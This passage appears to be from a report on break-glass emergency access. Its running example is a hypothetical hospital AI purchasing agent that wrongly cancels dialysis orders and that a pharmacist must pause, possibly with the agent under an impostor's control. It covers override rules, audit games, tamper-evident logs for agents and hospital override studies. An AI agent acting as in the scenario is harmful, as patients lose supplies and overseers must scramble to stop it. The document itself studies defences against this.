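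Because every level includes the regular policy, activating one never takes away anyone's rights. That is right for doctors but wrong for an AI agent that is doing damage. Brucker and Petritsch cover this case with a second set of policies, each stricter than the regular one:

*L*deny = { *p* : *p* ⊑ *r* and *p* ≠ *r* }.

The system then allows an action only if the regular policy allows it and no active emergency policy forbids it. The hospital group could use both sets at once, so that one declaration lets the pharmacist pause the agent and removes the agent's "cancel order" permission.

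The software also needs a way to decide whether an emergency exists. Marinovic, Dulay and Sloman (2014), in *Rumpole*, criticised earlier break-glass languages for assuming there was no emergency whenever evidence of one was missing. Their language, Rumpole, can represent gaps and conflicts in the evidence, so a rule can treat "no emergency" differently from "not known". This matters because a flood or cyberattack may disable the sensors that would have reported it. Marinovic's doctoral thesis, also called *Rumpole*, describes how a rule can respond to missing evidence by imposing stricter obligations or involving another person. The rule can also respond if the user then fails to meet an obligation.

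### An override rule in pseudocode

A rule for the pharmacist's override could take its warning from BTG-RBAC, its treatment of obligations from Generic Break Glass and its treatment of missing evidence from Rumpole.

```
WHEN a user asks to pause the purchasing agent:

  IF the user's normal role allows it:
      ALLOW

  IF the user is not a pharmacist on duty:
      REFUSE

  IF reliable records show that no delivery is at risk:
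      REFUSE

  WARN the user that managers will review this override
  REQUIRE a confirmation, a written reason and a new identity check

  IF the user fails or declines any of these:
      REFUSE

  IF the log or the alert system is down:
      REFUSE

  IF reliable records show that deliveries are at risk:
      ALLOW "pause" for 60 minutes
  ELSE (the records are missing or contradict each other):
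      ALLOW "pause" for 15 minutes
      PHONE a second pharmacist to confirm

  OBLIGATIONS:
      LOG the user, the time, the reason and every action
      ALERT the purchasing manager, the deputy and security
      END the permission when its time runs out
      IF the agent is still paused at 03:45, PHONE the deputy
      REVIEW the override by the end of the next working day
```

The system refuses an override when the log or alert system is down, following Brucker and Petritsch, who treat a request as denied if the system cannot meet every obligation. This stops an attacker from disabling the log and then using the override unseen. But a logging fault, whether accidental or caused by an attacker, can lock out the pharmacist. An impostor gains little from a pause, so the hospital group might prefer to let the pharmacist pause the agent during a fault and keep a temporary log on the local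 machine. The strict rule is better for powers such as directing purchases.

### Three ways to build it

NIST's catalogue of security controls, Special Publication 800-53, covers break-glass access in two entries. AC-3(10), on audited override, lets specified roles override automated access rules under specified conditions. AC-2(2) requires systems to remove or disable temporary and emergency accounts automatically after a set time. Each organisation chooses the roles, conditions and times, so two organisations can follow the same entries and still differ greatly in what an attacker could do with stolen emergency access.

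The main designs differ in what exists before the emergency.

| Design | What an attacker could steal in advance | What the theft would give |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed emergency account | The key or certificate that opens the account | Everything the account can do, often full control |
| Self-authorised override by known users | Any eligible person's ordinary account | The override, once the thief has clicked through the warning |
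| Temporary permission with several approvers | A requester's account and enough approvers' accounts, or control of the system that issues permissions | One short permission, or any permission that the system can issue |

**Sealed accounts** are the oldest of these designs. An administrator creates a powerful account in advance and locks away its credentials. Brucker and Petritsch note that these may be on a printed page, a smart card or a token. After an emergency, someone has to clean up, for example by changing the password.

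Microsoft advises customers of its cloud identity service, Entra ID, to create at least two break-glass accounts. These should exist only in the cloud, so that they still work if the organisation's own servers fail. They should use either a passkey (a digital key that replaces a password) or a certificate. Microsoft's *Plan and implement emergency access (breakglass) accounts* recommends permanently giving them the role of Global Administrator, which controls the organisation's entire Entra ID system. The accounts belong to no individual, and "dual-control" procedures prevent anyone from using the credentials alone. Microsoft once exempted these accounts from multifactor authentication, which requires more than one proof of identity, but Practical 365, a trade site, reports that the exemption has ended.

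A sealed account is dangerous in the wrong hands. But because nobody uses it in normal work, any sign-in outside a drill or a declared emergency is suspicious, and a simple alarm can catch it.

Permanent emergency access can create the same kind of target, even if designers don't call it an account. In *Patient-centric health data sovereignty*, Rodrigues, Amorim and colleagues (2023) built a platform on which patients encrypt their medical records and choose who may read them. A trusted government body can also read every file from the moment a patient uploads it, in case of an emergency. The body never has to wait for a patient's consent, but a thief who took over its account and private key could read every record on the platform.

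**Self-authorised overrides** need no special accounts, which Brucker and Petritsch count as a security gain because there is nothing extra to lose or steal. But the right to override is attached to ordinary accounts, which people use all day on many machines. If 500 doctors can break the glass, an attacker has 500 accounts to try. A warning about accountability that may deter a doctor won't deter someone who has stolen the doctor's account, because the log will name the doctor. The new identity check in the pharmacist's rule helps unless the thief has also stolen the security key.

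With **temporary permissions**, nobody has powerful access until other people approve it, but waiting for approval causes delay. The UK Ministry of Justice's *Break Glass Process* is for staff who need urgent access to systems such as code repositories and cloud accounts. Before asking the central engineering team, they must try the owner of the resource, their own team, the wider business unit and senior managers. They then explain the request, the risk to the business and why the normal process won't work.

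The engineers check the story through other routes. They may contact the resource's nominated owners, or ask the person to repeat the request from a work account instead of a personal email address. Verification and approval can take "days, weeks or months", although the ministry may approve certain teams or uses in advance during an emergency. The ministry encourages owners to agree on authorised people and verification methods before anything goes wrong. The hospital group could do the same with the regional team, so that whoever answered at 02:30 would have a number to ring back.

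Requiring several approvers makes break-glass access harder to steal but increases the chance that too few of them will answer. In its entry on dual authorisation, NIST tells organisations to consider this risk where safety depends on an immediate response.

Ferreira and Lenzini show how to separate the power to grant access from the power to use it. In their example, a patient has received a worrying HIV test result while her doctor is travelling. The doctor's assistant cannot read the result, but can break the glass to give access to a substitute doctor, who otherwise has none. A thief would therefore need both accounts, while in a genuine emergency only one extra person has to be available.

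### Does emergency access require standing access?

In *The Data Enclave Advantage*, Bistolfi, Georgescu and Hodson (2025) propose emergency accounts that can do nothing except request access. Several people approve the request, the system grants a powerful permission for a short, fixed time, and the security team receives an immediate alert. Organisations often justify powerful permanent accounts by arguing that someone must be able to act at once in a crisis, an approach Bistolfi and colleagues call "fundamentally flawed".

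A guide on Microsoft's community site says emergency accounts need "always-on permissions" and should not depend on time-restricted activation. Microsoft's documentation describes how administrators can all be locked out if each needs approval to activate their powers and the only people who can approve are themselves inactive administrators.

Bistolfi and colleagues support their case with a breach at Microsoft, in which they say the attacker used an account with "exactly this type of elevated access". But they describe the attacker getting in through an old test account that had accumulated privileges over time. The breach is therefore a good argument for removing forgotten permissions, but weak evidence against a sealed account that sets off an alarm whenever someone signs in. The white paper also has no measurements of how the proposed process performs in an emergency, and all its authors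 work for or advise AlienGiraffe AI, the company behind the proposal.

Their process would still work in many emergencies, including the hospital one. At 02:35 the group's identity system is running normally, so it could issue the pharmacist a new permission to pause the agent. The pharmacist therefore needs no standing power to do so. But the identity system has standing power to grant access, so the hospital group still has to guard that system.

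The process fails when the emergency has disabled the identity system. *Break glass access*, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), lists four uses for emergency access. Three involve a failure or security incident at a sign-in service, and the fourth is the loss of an entire cloud or identity team. AWS's *SEC03-BP03 Establish emergency access process* recommends separate plans for different kinds of failure, including another way in if the central identity provider is down. AWS's *Break-glass access for Amazon EKS when federated identity fails* calls this problem a "circular dependency", because engineers cannot sign in to the systems they need to repair the sign-in service.

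NIST's catalogue distinguishes emergency accounts from "accounts of last resort". Emergency accounts are short-lived, and an organisation sets them up quickly in a crisis, sometimes bypassing normal approval. Accounts of last resort remain available for occasions such as a network failure and do not expire automatically. Many people call both kinds "break-glass accounts", which may explain some of the disagreement.

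An organisation needs only a small amount of standing emergency access, in case the system that issues permissions fails. It can use temporary permissions for all other emergency access, as long as enough approvers are on duty.

### The Facebook outage

On 4 October 2021 Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp went offline for about six hours. Santosh Janardhan, who ran Facebook's infrastructure, wrote the next day that engineers doing routine maintenance had issued a command to measure the spare capacity of the company's backbone, the network that links its data centres. The command disconnected the whole backbone instead. An auditing tool should have blocked it but had a bug.

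Facebook's domain name servers, which tell other computers where to find its websites, then made things worse. The company had designed each one to withdraw from the internet if it lost contact with the data centres, on the assumption that the fault was local. This time all the servers lost contact and withdrew.

The engineers could not log in remotely to undo the damage. The normal network and the separate out-of-band network were both down, and many of the internal tools for the repair depended on the missing domain name service. Facebook sent people to the data centres, but the buildings were hard to enter, and the company had made the equipment inside hard to modify even with physical access. Activating the procedures that let the engineers work on the machines took extra time.

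Facebook's measures to keep intruders out delayed its own authorised staff, even though no attacker was involved. Janardhan thought better everyday security was worth a slower recovery from a rare event. That is a reasonable choice for a social network, but the hospital group has less than three and a half hours between the first cancellation and the loading of the lorries.

Facebook had rehearsed major failures, and Janardhan credited the drills with helping it restore services without overloading its systems. But it had never rehearsed losing the whole backbone. A payment technology company described by AWS tested its emergency route more thoroughly, trying it across more than 50 AWS accounts before a risky migration. The migration went ahead without any lockouts, but the company never had to recover from a real outage, so the test shows only that the route worked when its engineers tried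 it.

### Opening only the relevant records

Most of these designs focus on who gets access in an emergency. *An Extended Consent-Based Access Control Framework* (Muslim and Grégoire, 2026) describes a medical records system that also limits what they can access. Patients normally decide who may read which records. In an emergency, a clinician can override those choices but receives only the records relevant to the patient's condition.

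The clinician does not ask for a particular record. The request contains the clinician's verified identity, a biometric identification of the patient, such as a fingerprint, and readings from medical devices, such as heart rate, blood pressure and oxygen level. Fixed rules turn the readings into a set *S* of emergency states, for example cardiac arrest or stroke. A table *E*, prepared in advance, pairs each state with the labels of relevant records. The labels that the emergency opens are

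*L* = { *l* : (*s*, *l*) is in *E* for some *s* in *S* }.

A separate authority checks the request and issues a digitally signed token that lists the clinician, the patient, the permitted labels and an expiry time. The record system then releases only material with at least one of those labels and logs the token's use.

Muslim and Grégoire tested the design on artificial records. With 500 items in the record, a trauma case opened 110 of them (22%) and a case of low blood sugar opened 35 (7%). With 1,000 items, the shares fell to 14.5% and 4.5%. They measured how much the system withheld but did not test whether a doctor would have needed any of it. That would depend on how well people had labelled real records and whether the table covered unusual cases. For example, a doctor treating a patient whose blood pressure has collapsed because of a rare drug reaction may need a record that nobody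 had linked to low blood pressure.

Under this design, a thief who stole a clinician's password would also need the patient's biometric data and a convincing set of readings, and would then get only part of the record. The authority that signs the tokens is a more valuable target, because anyone who stole its key could forge a token for any patient, with every label on it.

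## Can checking after use deter misuse?

Checking after use can deter employees who expect their employer to identify and punish them. It does much less against a thief with a stolen account or an attacker in another country, and it cannot undo permanent harm. The pharmacist's override still relies on checking after use, because nobody decides until morning whether the emergency was real.

One argument for auditing after use is that emergencies are hard to list in advance. Administrators can prepare a special route for an exception they foresee, as Povey notes, but hardly for something like the broken printer settings. Even everyday access is hard to write rules for. Medical students and junior doctors may change departments as often as weekly, according to *Explanation-Based Auditing* (Fabbri and LeFevre, 2011), so a list of who may see which patient soon goes out of date.

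Auditing after use postpones judgement until more evidence is available. At 02:35 the software may be unable to tell whether the pharmacist's stated reason is true, but in the morning the purchasing manager can ring the supplier to check. The prospect of that call should discourage people from inventing reasons. Zhao and Johnson (2010), in *Managing Information Access in Data-Rich Enterprises with Escalation and Incentives*, modelled a firm that lets employees raise their own access, audits what they do with it and attaches incentives to the result. In the model, this policy can control both excessive and insufficient access.

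### What has to be in place

Audit-after-use depends on five conditions, and any of them could fail in the hospital case.

| Condition | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| A known person | Someone else is using the pharmacist's account |
| A complete log | The log shows the pause but not what the user did next |
| A reviewer who can recognise misuse | The manager cannot tell a real shortage from an invented one |
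| A penalty that matters to the user | The pharmacist is leaving the job on Friday |
| Harm that someone can repair | The pause runs past 04:00 and a ward runs out of a drug |

Povey also assumes that most people behave well and seldom need the override. Otherwise the cost of checking and repairing would outweigh the benefit.

Hospitals have not always met even the conditions they control. For *Analysis of the quality of hospital information systems audit trails*, Cruz-Correia, Boldt and colleagues (2013) approached eight Portuguese hospitals about their records of who had looked at what, and five took part. The hospitals had about 21 information systems each, but each IT manager could name only one that kept such records. One IT department had switched off this record-keeping in its laboratory system. The managers reported that people very rarely or never asked for the records, and the managers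 did not think it was their job to control who looked at patient data.

The researchers obtained seven of these audit trails. Only three had fields for all four essentials: the user, the time, the patient and the information accessed. The sample is small, and hospitals may have improved since the data were collected in 2011 and 2012. But staff who knew that nobody read the log would have had little reason to fear it.

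### How much checking is enough?

Suppose that misusing an override would bring someone a gain *g*. Reviewers detect and punish misuse with probability *p*, and the penalty costs that person *L*. The expected penalty is *p* × *L*, so misuse doesn't pay when

*p* × *L* > *g*.

The reasoning goes back to economist Gary Becker's 1968 work on crime and punishment. *Audit Games* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2013) applies that work to organisations that audit their own staff.

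A hospital worker who could sell a celebrity's test results for $500, but would lose $20,000 in wages if fired, is deterred only if *p* exceeds 500/20,000, or 2.5%. Reviewers will miss some cases. If they recognise half of the misuse they look at, the hospital has to review more than 5% of uses, which is more than 50 reviews a day if there are 1,000 uses a day.

In the formula, the worker keeps the $500 even after being caught. Recovering the money would lower the threshold only to about 2.4%, so it makes little difference when the penalty is large. The reviewers' skill matters much more. If they miss half of all misuse, *p* cannot rise above 50% even if they review everything, and a $20,000 penalty cannot deter anyone who stands to gain more than $10,000.

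A 2.5% chance of punishment per misuse also works better against habitual snoopers than against someone who needs the override only once. A person who misuses it 28 times has about an even chance of getting caught at least once, while someone who uses it once to do something drastic has a 97.5% chance of getting away with it.

A harsher penalty seems to be the cheapest way to satisfy the condition. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) reports that China's export control authority fines companies five to ten times their turnover from an unlicensed export. If the fine is ten times the gain, a 10% chance of punishment makes the offence break even. Das and colleagues prove that in their model, which covers problems such as false benefit claims, raising the penalty or making audits cheaper never leaves the auditor worse off.

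That result depends on auditors never punishing an honest person, and reviewers of emergency access will sometimes get it wrong. Suppose the hospital reviews 5% of uses and reviewers wrongly condemn one honest use in ten. An honest pharmacist then faces an expected penalty of 0.05 × 0.1 × $20,000 = $100 per use, for an act that brings no personal gain. Doubling the penalty would double this amount too, and some pharmacists would leave the agent running. Blocki and colleagues do count punishment as a drawback in their model, because heavy fines can create a fearful workplace and reduce productivity. For emergency access, improving the reviewers is safer than raising the penalties.

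### Audit games

The calculation so far treats all misuse as alike, but a snooper can choose whose record to open and will prefer one that the auditors neglect. An audit game is a mathematical model of this contest. In the version by Blocki and colleagues, a hospital has *n* targets, such as accesses to records, and can audit only one. It chooses a probability *p*ᵢ of auditing each target *i*, and a punishment *x*. An employee who attacks target *i* gets *U*ᵢ if the hospital doesn't audit it, and a smaller amount *A*ᵢ, minus the punishment, if it does. The employee's expected payoff is

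*p*ᵢ(*A*ᵢ − *x*) + (1 − *p*ᵢ)*U*ᵢ.

The hospital first commits to the audit probabilities and the punishment, expecting the employee to learn them and pick the target with the highest payoff. The employee knows the odds of an audit for every record but not which one the hospital will audit. Blocki and colleagues compare this to cryptography, where a good method stays secure even when everyone knows how it works.

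In *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014), an inspector who publicly commits in advance to the threshold probability makes the other side comply. If the inspector cannot commit, both sides act unpredictably and some violations continue. But the other side has to believe the commitment. A hospital that has found no misuse for a year will be tempted to give its reviewers other work, and staff who notice this may doubt that the checks will continue.

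*Get Your Workload in Order* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2018) tested a game of this kind on access logs from Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. On a typical workday, the hospital's staff accessed patient records about 1.8 million times and set off more than 30,000 alerts, far more than its privacy officials could investigate. The test used 28 workdays of logs and a narrower set of alerts, about 420 a day. These alerts were for accesses in which the employee and patient shared a surname, department, address or neighbourhood. The auditor investigated the different kinds of alert in a random order and limited the effort spent on each kind.

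In the model, investigating 90 or more alerts a day, less than a quarter of the total, deterred every potential attacker. A simpler strategy of always investigating the most harmful kind of alert first did very badly, because attackers could predict it and choose an attack that triggered another kind.

Yan and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the gains and penalties ad hoc, and that a quarter is high coverage in practice. A quarter of all 30,000 alerts would be 7,500 investigations a day. The test also calculated the attackers' behavior by assuming they knew the policy and responded perfectly, whereas a real employee may have only a vague idea of the odds of being audited. The finding about predictable audits is more likely to apply to real employees, since it requires only that attackers notice a pattern.

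Another assumption of the game is that nobody manipulates the flow of alerts, because the effort would outweigh the benefit of viewing a few medical records undetected. Control of an AI agent could be worth much more, so an attacker might set off hundreds of false alarms to hide one real intrusion.

Most operators of AI agents should not need a random sample. If staff use the override only a few times a year, the hospital group can review every use, and *p* then depends mainly on whether the reviewers recognise misuse. *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (2014) allows for auditors who lack the expertise or authority to check certain targets. A privacy officer who is good at spotting snoopers may not know whether an order for dialysis fluid needed reinstating.

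### Explaining away the innocent uses

Reviewers have less to read if software can first set aside the uses that have an obvious reason. Fabbri and LeFevre built a system that looks for the reason elsewhere in the hospital's database. If Dr Dave opened Alice's record and the appointments table shows that she had an appointment with him, the appointment explains the access. If a nurse opened it, the explanation may take an extra step: the nurse works with Dr Dave, who had the appointment. Each explanation is a path through the database from the patient to the person who opened the record. If Dr Dave opened the record, Alice's appointment with somebody else does not explain his access unless something connects that person to him.

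Administrators can write general templates for these paths, or software can search for paths that explain many accesses and propose them for approval. Databases often don't record who works with whom, so Fabbri and LeFevre inferred working groups by finding staff who opened the same patients' records.

Researchers tested the method on a week of logs from the University of Michigan Health System, covering about 4.5 million accesses by 12,000 users. Simple templates explained 90% of the accesses, and adding the inferred groups raised the figure to over 94% on the last day of the week. At that rate, reviewers would still have up to 270,000 unexplained accesses a week. Many would be innocent, because the method had trouble explaining accesses by staff who work all over the hospital, such as anaesthetists and the nurses who help with drips.

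Most of the 90% were repeat accesses, which the software explained by the same person having opened the same record before. It would therefore also count a snooper's second look at a record as explained. The simple templates explained only 11% of first-time accesses. Adding groups and data on laboratory tests, medication and X-rays raised this to about 73%.

Explaining more accesses also produces more false explanations. To measure these, Fabbri and LeFevre mixed the real log with an equally large fake one that paired staff and patients at random. Using groups at one level of detail, about 93% of the first accesses that the software explained were real. This fell to 66% after they added the extra data. Random pairs are also an easy test, because a real snooper is more likely to look up a colleague or a neighbour, and may be given an innocent explanation just for working in the patient's department.

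Later researchers tried machine learning instead. In 2014, Menon and colleagues compared each user's accesses with those of similar users. But according to *Adoption and Effectiveness of AI-Based Anomaly Detection* (2026), they relied on past data from a single site and left out context such as the time of day.

An emergency override is a hard case for any of these methods because it is often a first access by someone with no recorded connection to the patient or system. The hospital group could still check the pharmacist's written reason against three records. The staff rota would show that the pharmacist was on duty, the agent's log would show the cancelled dialysis order, and the phone system would show the unanswered call to the manager. If all three match, the morning review could take five minutes. An attacker who had caused the emergency could match all three as well, so the manager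 would still need to ask why the agent had started cancelling orders.

### Logs that reveal tampering

Reviewers can also be misled by a log that someone has altered. A common defence uses a hash, a short fingerprint that a program computes from a piece of data and that changes if anyone changes the data. In a hash-chained log, the fingerprint of each entry also covers the fingerprint of the entry before it. If *m*ᵢ is the content of entry *i* and *H* is the hash function,

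*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *i*, *m*ᵢ).

If a corrupt administrator changes entry 40, its fingerprint no longer matches the one that went into entry 41, and anyone who recomputes the chain will find the break. The administrator could hide the break by recomputing every entry from 40 onwards. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design that authorises an agent's actions from a separate machine, therefore lets operators copy the latest fingerprint to outside storage that nobody can rewrite. A forged chain will not match that copy.

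The method is much older than AI agents. *NovaFabric* (2026) traces it to Haber and Stornetta's work on time-stamping documents. In a simple chain, checking one entry can require working through many others. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, arranged the fingerprints in a tree instead, where each one covers the two below it and the top one covers the whole log. For a log of 80 million events, they estimated that a chain might need 800 megabytes of data to prove that it contained a particular event, while their tree needed three kilobytes. A chain is enough for a hospital with a handful of overrides a month.

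Neither structure helps if nobody checks it. Crosby and Wallach assume at least one honest auditor and point out that tampering will go undiscovered in any part of the log that nobody audits.

A hash chain also cannot reveal an event that never entered the log. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which the program running an agent kept a hash-chained log about itself. The experimenters introduced 28 omissions and fabrications. Checking that log exposed none of them, while a log kept outside the program exposed all 28. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes a tamper-evident log for agents, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals.

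Who keeps the log therefore matters at least as much as the cryptography. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that if an operator keeps the log within its own systems, everyone else still has to trust that operator. After a disputed override, the hospital group might want to hide its agent's mistakes, and the regional team might want to hide its own mistakes. The company that hosts the agent could record each command as it reaches the control plane and send the latest fingerprint to both every few minutes.

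### Where deterrence fails

Fabbri and LeFevre recall that the US State Department fired employees in 2008 for looking at Barack Obama's passport file. The department could do so because it knew who they were and employed them, which is rarely true of a thief with a stolen account.

The deterrence condition can include this problem if *p* is split into its parts:

*p* = *r* × *d* × *a*,

where *r* is the share of uses that reviewers check, *d* is the chance that they recognise misuse when they see it, and *a* is the chance that the penalty then reaches the right person. The earlier example assumed that *a* was 1. If investigators can trace and punish only one thief in ten, the hospital has to review more than 50% of uses instead of 5%. If they can trace only one in 25, reviewing every use would not be enough. For an attacker in a country that won't investigate or extradite, *a* may be close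 to zero, and then no realistic amount of review will deter them.

The review is also unfair to a pharmacist whose account is stolen. The log shows the pharmacist's account, so the pharmacist has to prove that someone else used it. Colleagues who hear about this may become reluctant to use the override.

Even when the attacker is an identifiable employee, the condition compares the penalty with the attacker's gain and ignores the victims' losses. An employee might take $5,000 from a rival supplier to cancel an order, leaving a ward without dialysis fluid. A hospital that sets its review rate according to the size of the bribe may deter most people, but someone who goes ahead anyway can do harm that no penalty can make up for. Povey's requirement that every action have a tested way to undo it addresses this problem directly, but it rules out many actions responders might want an agent to take.

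Late discovery makes the damage worse. Attackers exploited the credit agency Equifax for at least two months before anyone noticed, exposing the data of 143 million Americans (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2019, *To Warn or Not to Warn*). An AI agent under an impostor's control could do its damage long before the next morning's review.

### Alerts, delays and caps

An immediate alert starts the review while there is still time to intervene. It should go to the account's owner as well as to managers. A pharmacist woken at home by a message about an override in their name knows at once that something is wrong, which no reviewer could tell from the log. The message has to go to a device that the thief doesn't control, and somebody has to be available to act on it, unlike the purchasing manager in the hospital case, who wasn't answering the phone.

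The system can also warn the user before the override takes effect. Yan and colleagues' 2019 paper shows how warnings can stretch a small audit budget. In their payoffs for the most serious kind of alert, an attacker gains 800 points by escaping an audit and loses 6,000 if audited. The attacker should give up if the chance of an audit exceeds 800/6,800, or about 11.8%.

Suppose the hospital can audit only 6% of these accesses. Without warnings, the attacker goes ahead. If the system instead warns a random half of users and the hospital spends its whole audit budget on that half, a warned attacker faces a 12% chance of an audit and gives up. An unwarned attacker faces no audit, but the hospital stops half of the attacks instead of catching 6% of them afterwards. An attacker could keep trying until no warning appears, so the hospital has to reserve some of its budget to investigate people who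 back out and return.

In tests on 15 days of Vanderbilt's logs, with a budget of about 50 audits a day, the auditor did better with these warnings than without them. But warnings also frighten honest users. Yan and colleagues assumed that honest users would back out after 18.6% of warnings, the rate at which Vanderbilt's staff had done so. They counted each such case as a loss of one to ten points, and each missed attack as a loss of 400 to 2,000. Those values may suit a system for catching people who snoop in a celebrity's medical record, but one to ten points would be far too low for a pharmacist who backs out of pausing an agent that is cancelling dialysis supplies. Their analysis shows that it is best to turn the warnings off when the loss from frightening honest users is too high.

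A delay gives the people who receive an alert a chance to object. The hospital group could let the pharmacist pause the agent at once but hold any new purchase for 30 minutes. At 02:35 the group would have time to wait, since the suppliers don't load their lorries until 05:00. But a purchase requested at 04:45 would be held until after loading had started, and an attacker who knew the rule might choose that time to claim an emergency. The group would need to decide in advance who could waive the delay.

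Of these measures, only a cap on what one use can do still works when nobody responds and the attacker does not fear punishment. An override might let the user reinstate orders that the agent had cancelled that night, but not place new ones or change a supplier's bank details. A cap also makes ordinary employees easier to deter. If it cuts the possible gain in the earlier example from $500 to $100, the hospital needs to review just over 1% of uses instead of 5%, or a little more than ten a day out of 1,000.

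The cap on override uses has to apply to the agent as a whole, since a thief with five stolen accounts could otherwise use the override five times. Some real emergencies will need more uses than the cap allows, and for those the system can require a second person's approval.

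## What happened when hospitals let staff override record access?

In the hospitals studied, staff came to override record access restrictions routinely, and managers did little to follow up. No study has measured whether the overrides helped patients. The best evidence is about deterring snooping. In one trial, nearly all the staff who had snooped in a patient's record stopped after a single warning email.

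### Why patient records have an override

Care is often too unpredictable for strict access rules. Røstad's doctoral thesis, *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009), therefore argues that clinicians must be able to bypass access control when something unexpected happens, because in a crisis getting the information matters more than privacy. Hystad's Norwegian master's thesis, *Tilgangsstyring av elektronisk pasientjournal* (2014), follows Røstad in noting that other safety-critical systems, such as railway signals and nuclear plants, usually refuse access when there is doubt, whereas hospitals grant it.

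What clinicians see varies, but the system at São João, a large hospital in Porto, is typical. *Log Analysis of Human Computer Interactions Regarding Break The Glass Accesses* (Ferreira, Farinha and colleagues, 2013) describes what happens there when a doctor without permission tries to open a genetic report. A pop-up window explains the override, the law behind it and the possible consequences. To continue, the doctor must select one of two reasons, that they belong or should belong to the authorised group or that the matter is urgent, or type another.

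*A Portable, Patient-Possessed Health Record* (2026) proposes putting the override on a card that the patient carries. A clinician treating an unconscious patient would scan a code on the card, choose "Break Glass" and give a reason. As with other overrides, the access would be logged and reviewed later. The card is only a proposal, and the studies of overrides in use all concern staff acting inside their own hospitals.

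### What the rules require

The security rule of HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, requires organisations to have a procedure for obtaining necessary records in an emergency, but lets them choose the procedure. Since 2005 they have also had to "record and examine activity" in systems that hold patient data, as Rule, Chiang and Hribar (2019) note in *Using electronic health record audit logs to study clinical activity*. Virtually all American record systems now log at least who opened which patient's record, when, and what they did there, but not necessarily why they opened it.

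HL7, an organisation that sets standards for health data, requires record systems to log the reason for every successful override. Under its *TI.2.1.2.8 Extraordinary User Access (Break the Glass) Security Audit Trigger*, the log must also include the organisation, the system, the network address, the time, the triggering event and, if known, the user's identity. Because the requirement covers only successful overrides, a user who sees the warning and backs out need not appear in the log, even if that user is an attacker testing a stolen account. This part of the standard also doesn't require anyone to read the log.

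Norway's rules are stricter. *Fact sheet 14*, guidance for the Norwegian health sector, tells staff who grant themselves access to justify it and their employer to follow up each use as a nonconformity (a departure from normal procedure). Hospitals must check this kind of access for abuse and treat clear misuse as a data breach, according to Yeng, Nweke and colleagues in *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* (2021).

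### Half the records in Norway

In *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems* (2006), Røstad and Edsberg examined the logs of a Norwegian hospital record system that relied heavily on staff granting themselves access. Staff had opened about half of some 100,000 patient records this way, according to rounded figures from Yeng and colleagues. Røstad and Edsberg concluded that the uses were too frequent and widespread to count as exceptions, and that the log was too large to audit feasibly.

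If staff opened each of those 50,000 records only once, and a reviewer needed ten minutes to find out why, the follow-up would take more than 8,000 hours, or roughly a year's work for five people. *Access Control in Heterogenous Health Care Systems*, a Norwegian student thesis that simulated a fictional large hospital, similarly concluded that a complete audit was unfeasible and that checking even a few percent of the entries was a very large job.

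The Norwegian logs show how much staff used the override, but not what they used it for. A nurse who opened a record out of curiosity would have added one entry, the same as if she had opened it to treat the patient.

### Genetic reports in Porto

The Porto study gives more detail on the reasons. Portuguese law allows only a small group to read genetic information, and São João's ethics committee and board decided who belonged to it. Until May 2009 the record system let other staff open genetic reports anyway. After that, they saw the pop-up window when they tried. Ferreira and colleagues compared the logs from before and after the change.

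| | Before the override (18 months) | With the override (44 months) |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic reports available | 2,875 | 7,774 |
| Attempts by authorised staff | 159 | 567 |
| Attempts by other staff | 842 | 5,608 |
| Attempts by other staff that opened a report | 842 | 3,071 |

Authorised staff made only 16% of the attempts to read these reports at São João in the first period and 9% in the second. Most attempts came from people the access rules were not written for.

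Ferreira and colleagues were concerned that attempts had risen from about 56 a month to about 140. Much of the increase may reflect the larger number of reports, since the second period had 2.7 times as many reports and 2.5 times as many attempts each month. Allowing for that growth, unauthorised staff opened reports a little over half as often as before.

The fall came from users who stopped at the warning, which happened in 2,537 attempts (45%). Ferreira and colleagues count these as accesses that the override prevented, but some were probably false starts. In 93% of the 2,537 attempts, the user closed the browser instead of pressing the button marked "I don't want to see this report". User B, one of the three heaviest users, stopped 128 times and went ahead 131 times, so B seems to have often closed the window and then tried again. If many people did the same, the warning prevented far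 fewer than 2,537 accesses.

Staff gave urgency as the reason for about 40% of the overrides, and for 27% they said they belonged to the authorised group. The most common typed reason was that the user was treating the patient and had ordered the test. A doctor who orders a test has an obvious use for the result, but the rules did not take this into account.

The three heaviest users hardly varied their answers. User A claimed urgency in 134 of 137 overrides, and user C typed 124 times that they had asked for the patient's test. User B claimed to belong to the authorised group all 131 times. Somebody should have added B to the group in 2009 if the claim was true, or told B to stop if it wasn't. B was still giving the same answer in the second half of the study, which suggests that nobody had done either.

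### When the override releases a drug

Some hospitals also let staff override the controls on automated dispensing cabinets, which store drugs on the ward and record who takes them. Normally a pharmacist must verify the prescription before a nurse can take the drug, but the override lets the nurse take it before that check. The risk differs from that of a record override because the wrong drug can injure a patient within minutes.

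Jung, Walsh and colleagues (2025) reviewed 54 papers from 13 countries on these cabinets in *Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use*. One of the papers, by Paterson and colleagues, examined whether overrides in an American emergency department saved time. About 27% did not, because the pharmacist had verified the prescription by the time the patient received the drug, so the nurse could have used the normal route without delay.

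The review also recounts a well-known error in which someone used the override to get Versed, a brand of the sedative midazolam, but took out vecuronium, which paralyses the muscles. Another of the papers describes a death involving a cabinet. It recommends keeping paralysing drugs out of the cabinets, limiting the use of brand names, making staff type five letters of a drug's name when they search, and looking more closely at how staff use the override.

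Removing the most dangerous drugs from the cabinets limits the harm an override can do, but an emergency team must then get them elsewhere. One paper describes removing methotrexate and fentanyl from an emergency department's cabinets, so staff had to request them from the central pharmacy and a pharmacist screened every order.

Several of the papers look at why staff override when there is no emergency. Nurses may do it to avoid queues at the cabinet, or because they are unsure which overrides the hospital permits. Paterson and colleagues warn that overriding can become a habit, and recommend regular retraining. Rhodes and colleagues suggest making the nurse select the medical reason for the drug before the cabinet opens. This could prevent mix-ups between drugs with similar names, and would show administrators which problems lead nurses to override. Administrators would learn very little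 from answers like those of the three Porto users, so the choices would need to be more specific than "urgent".

### Did the overrides help patients?

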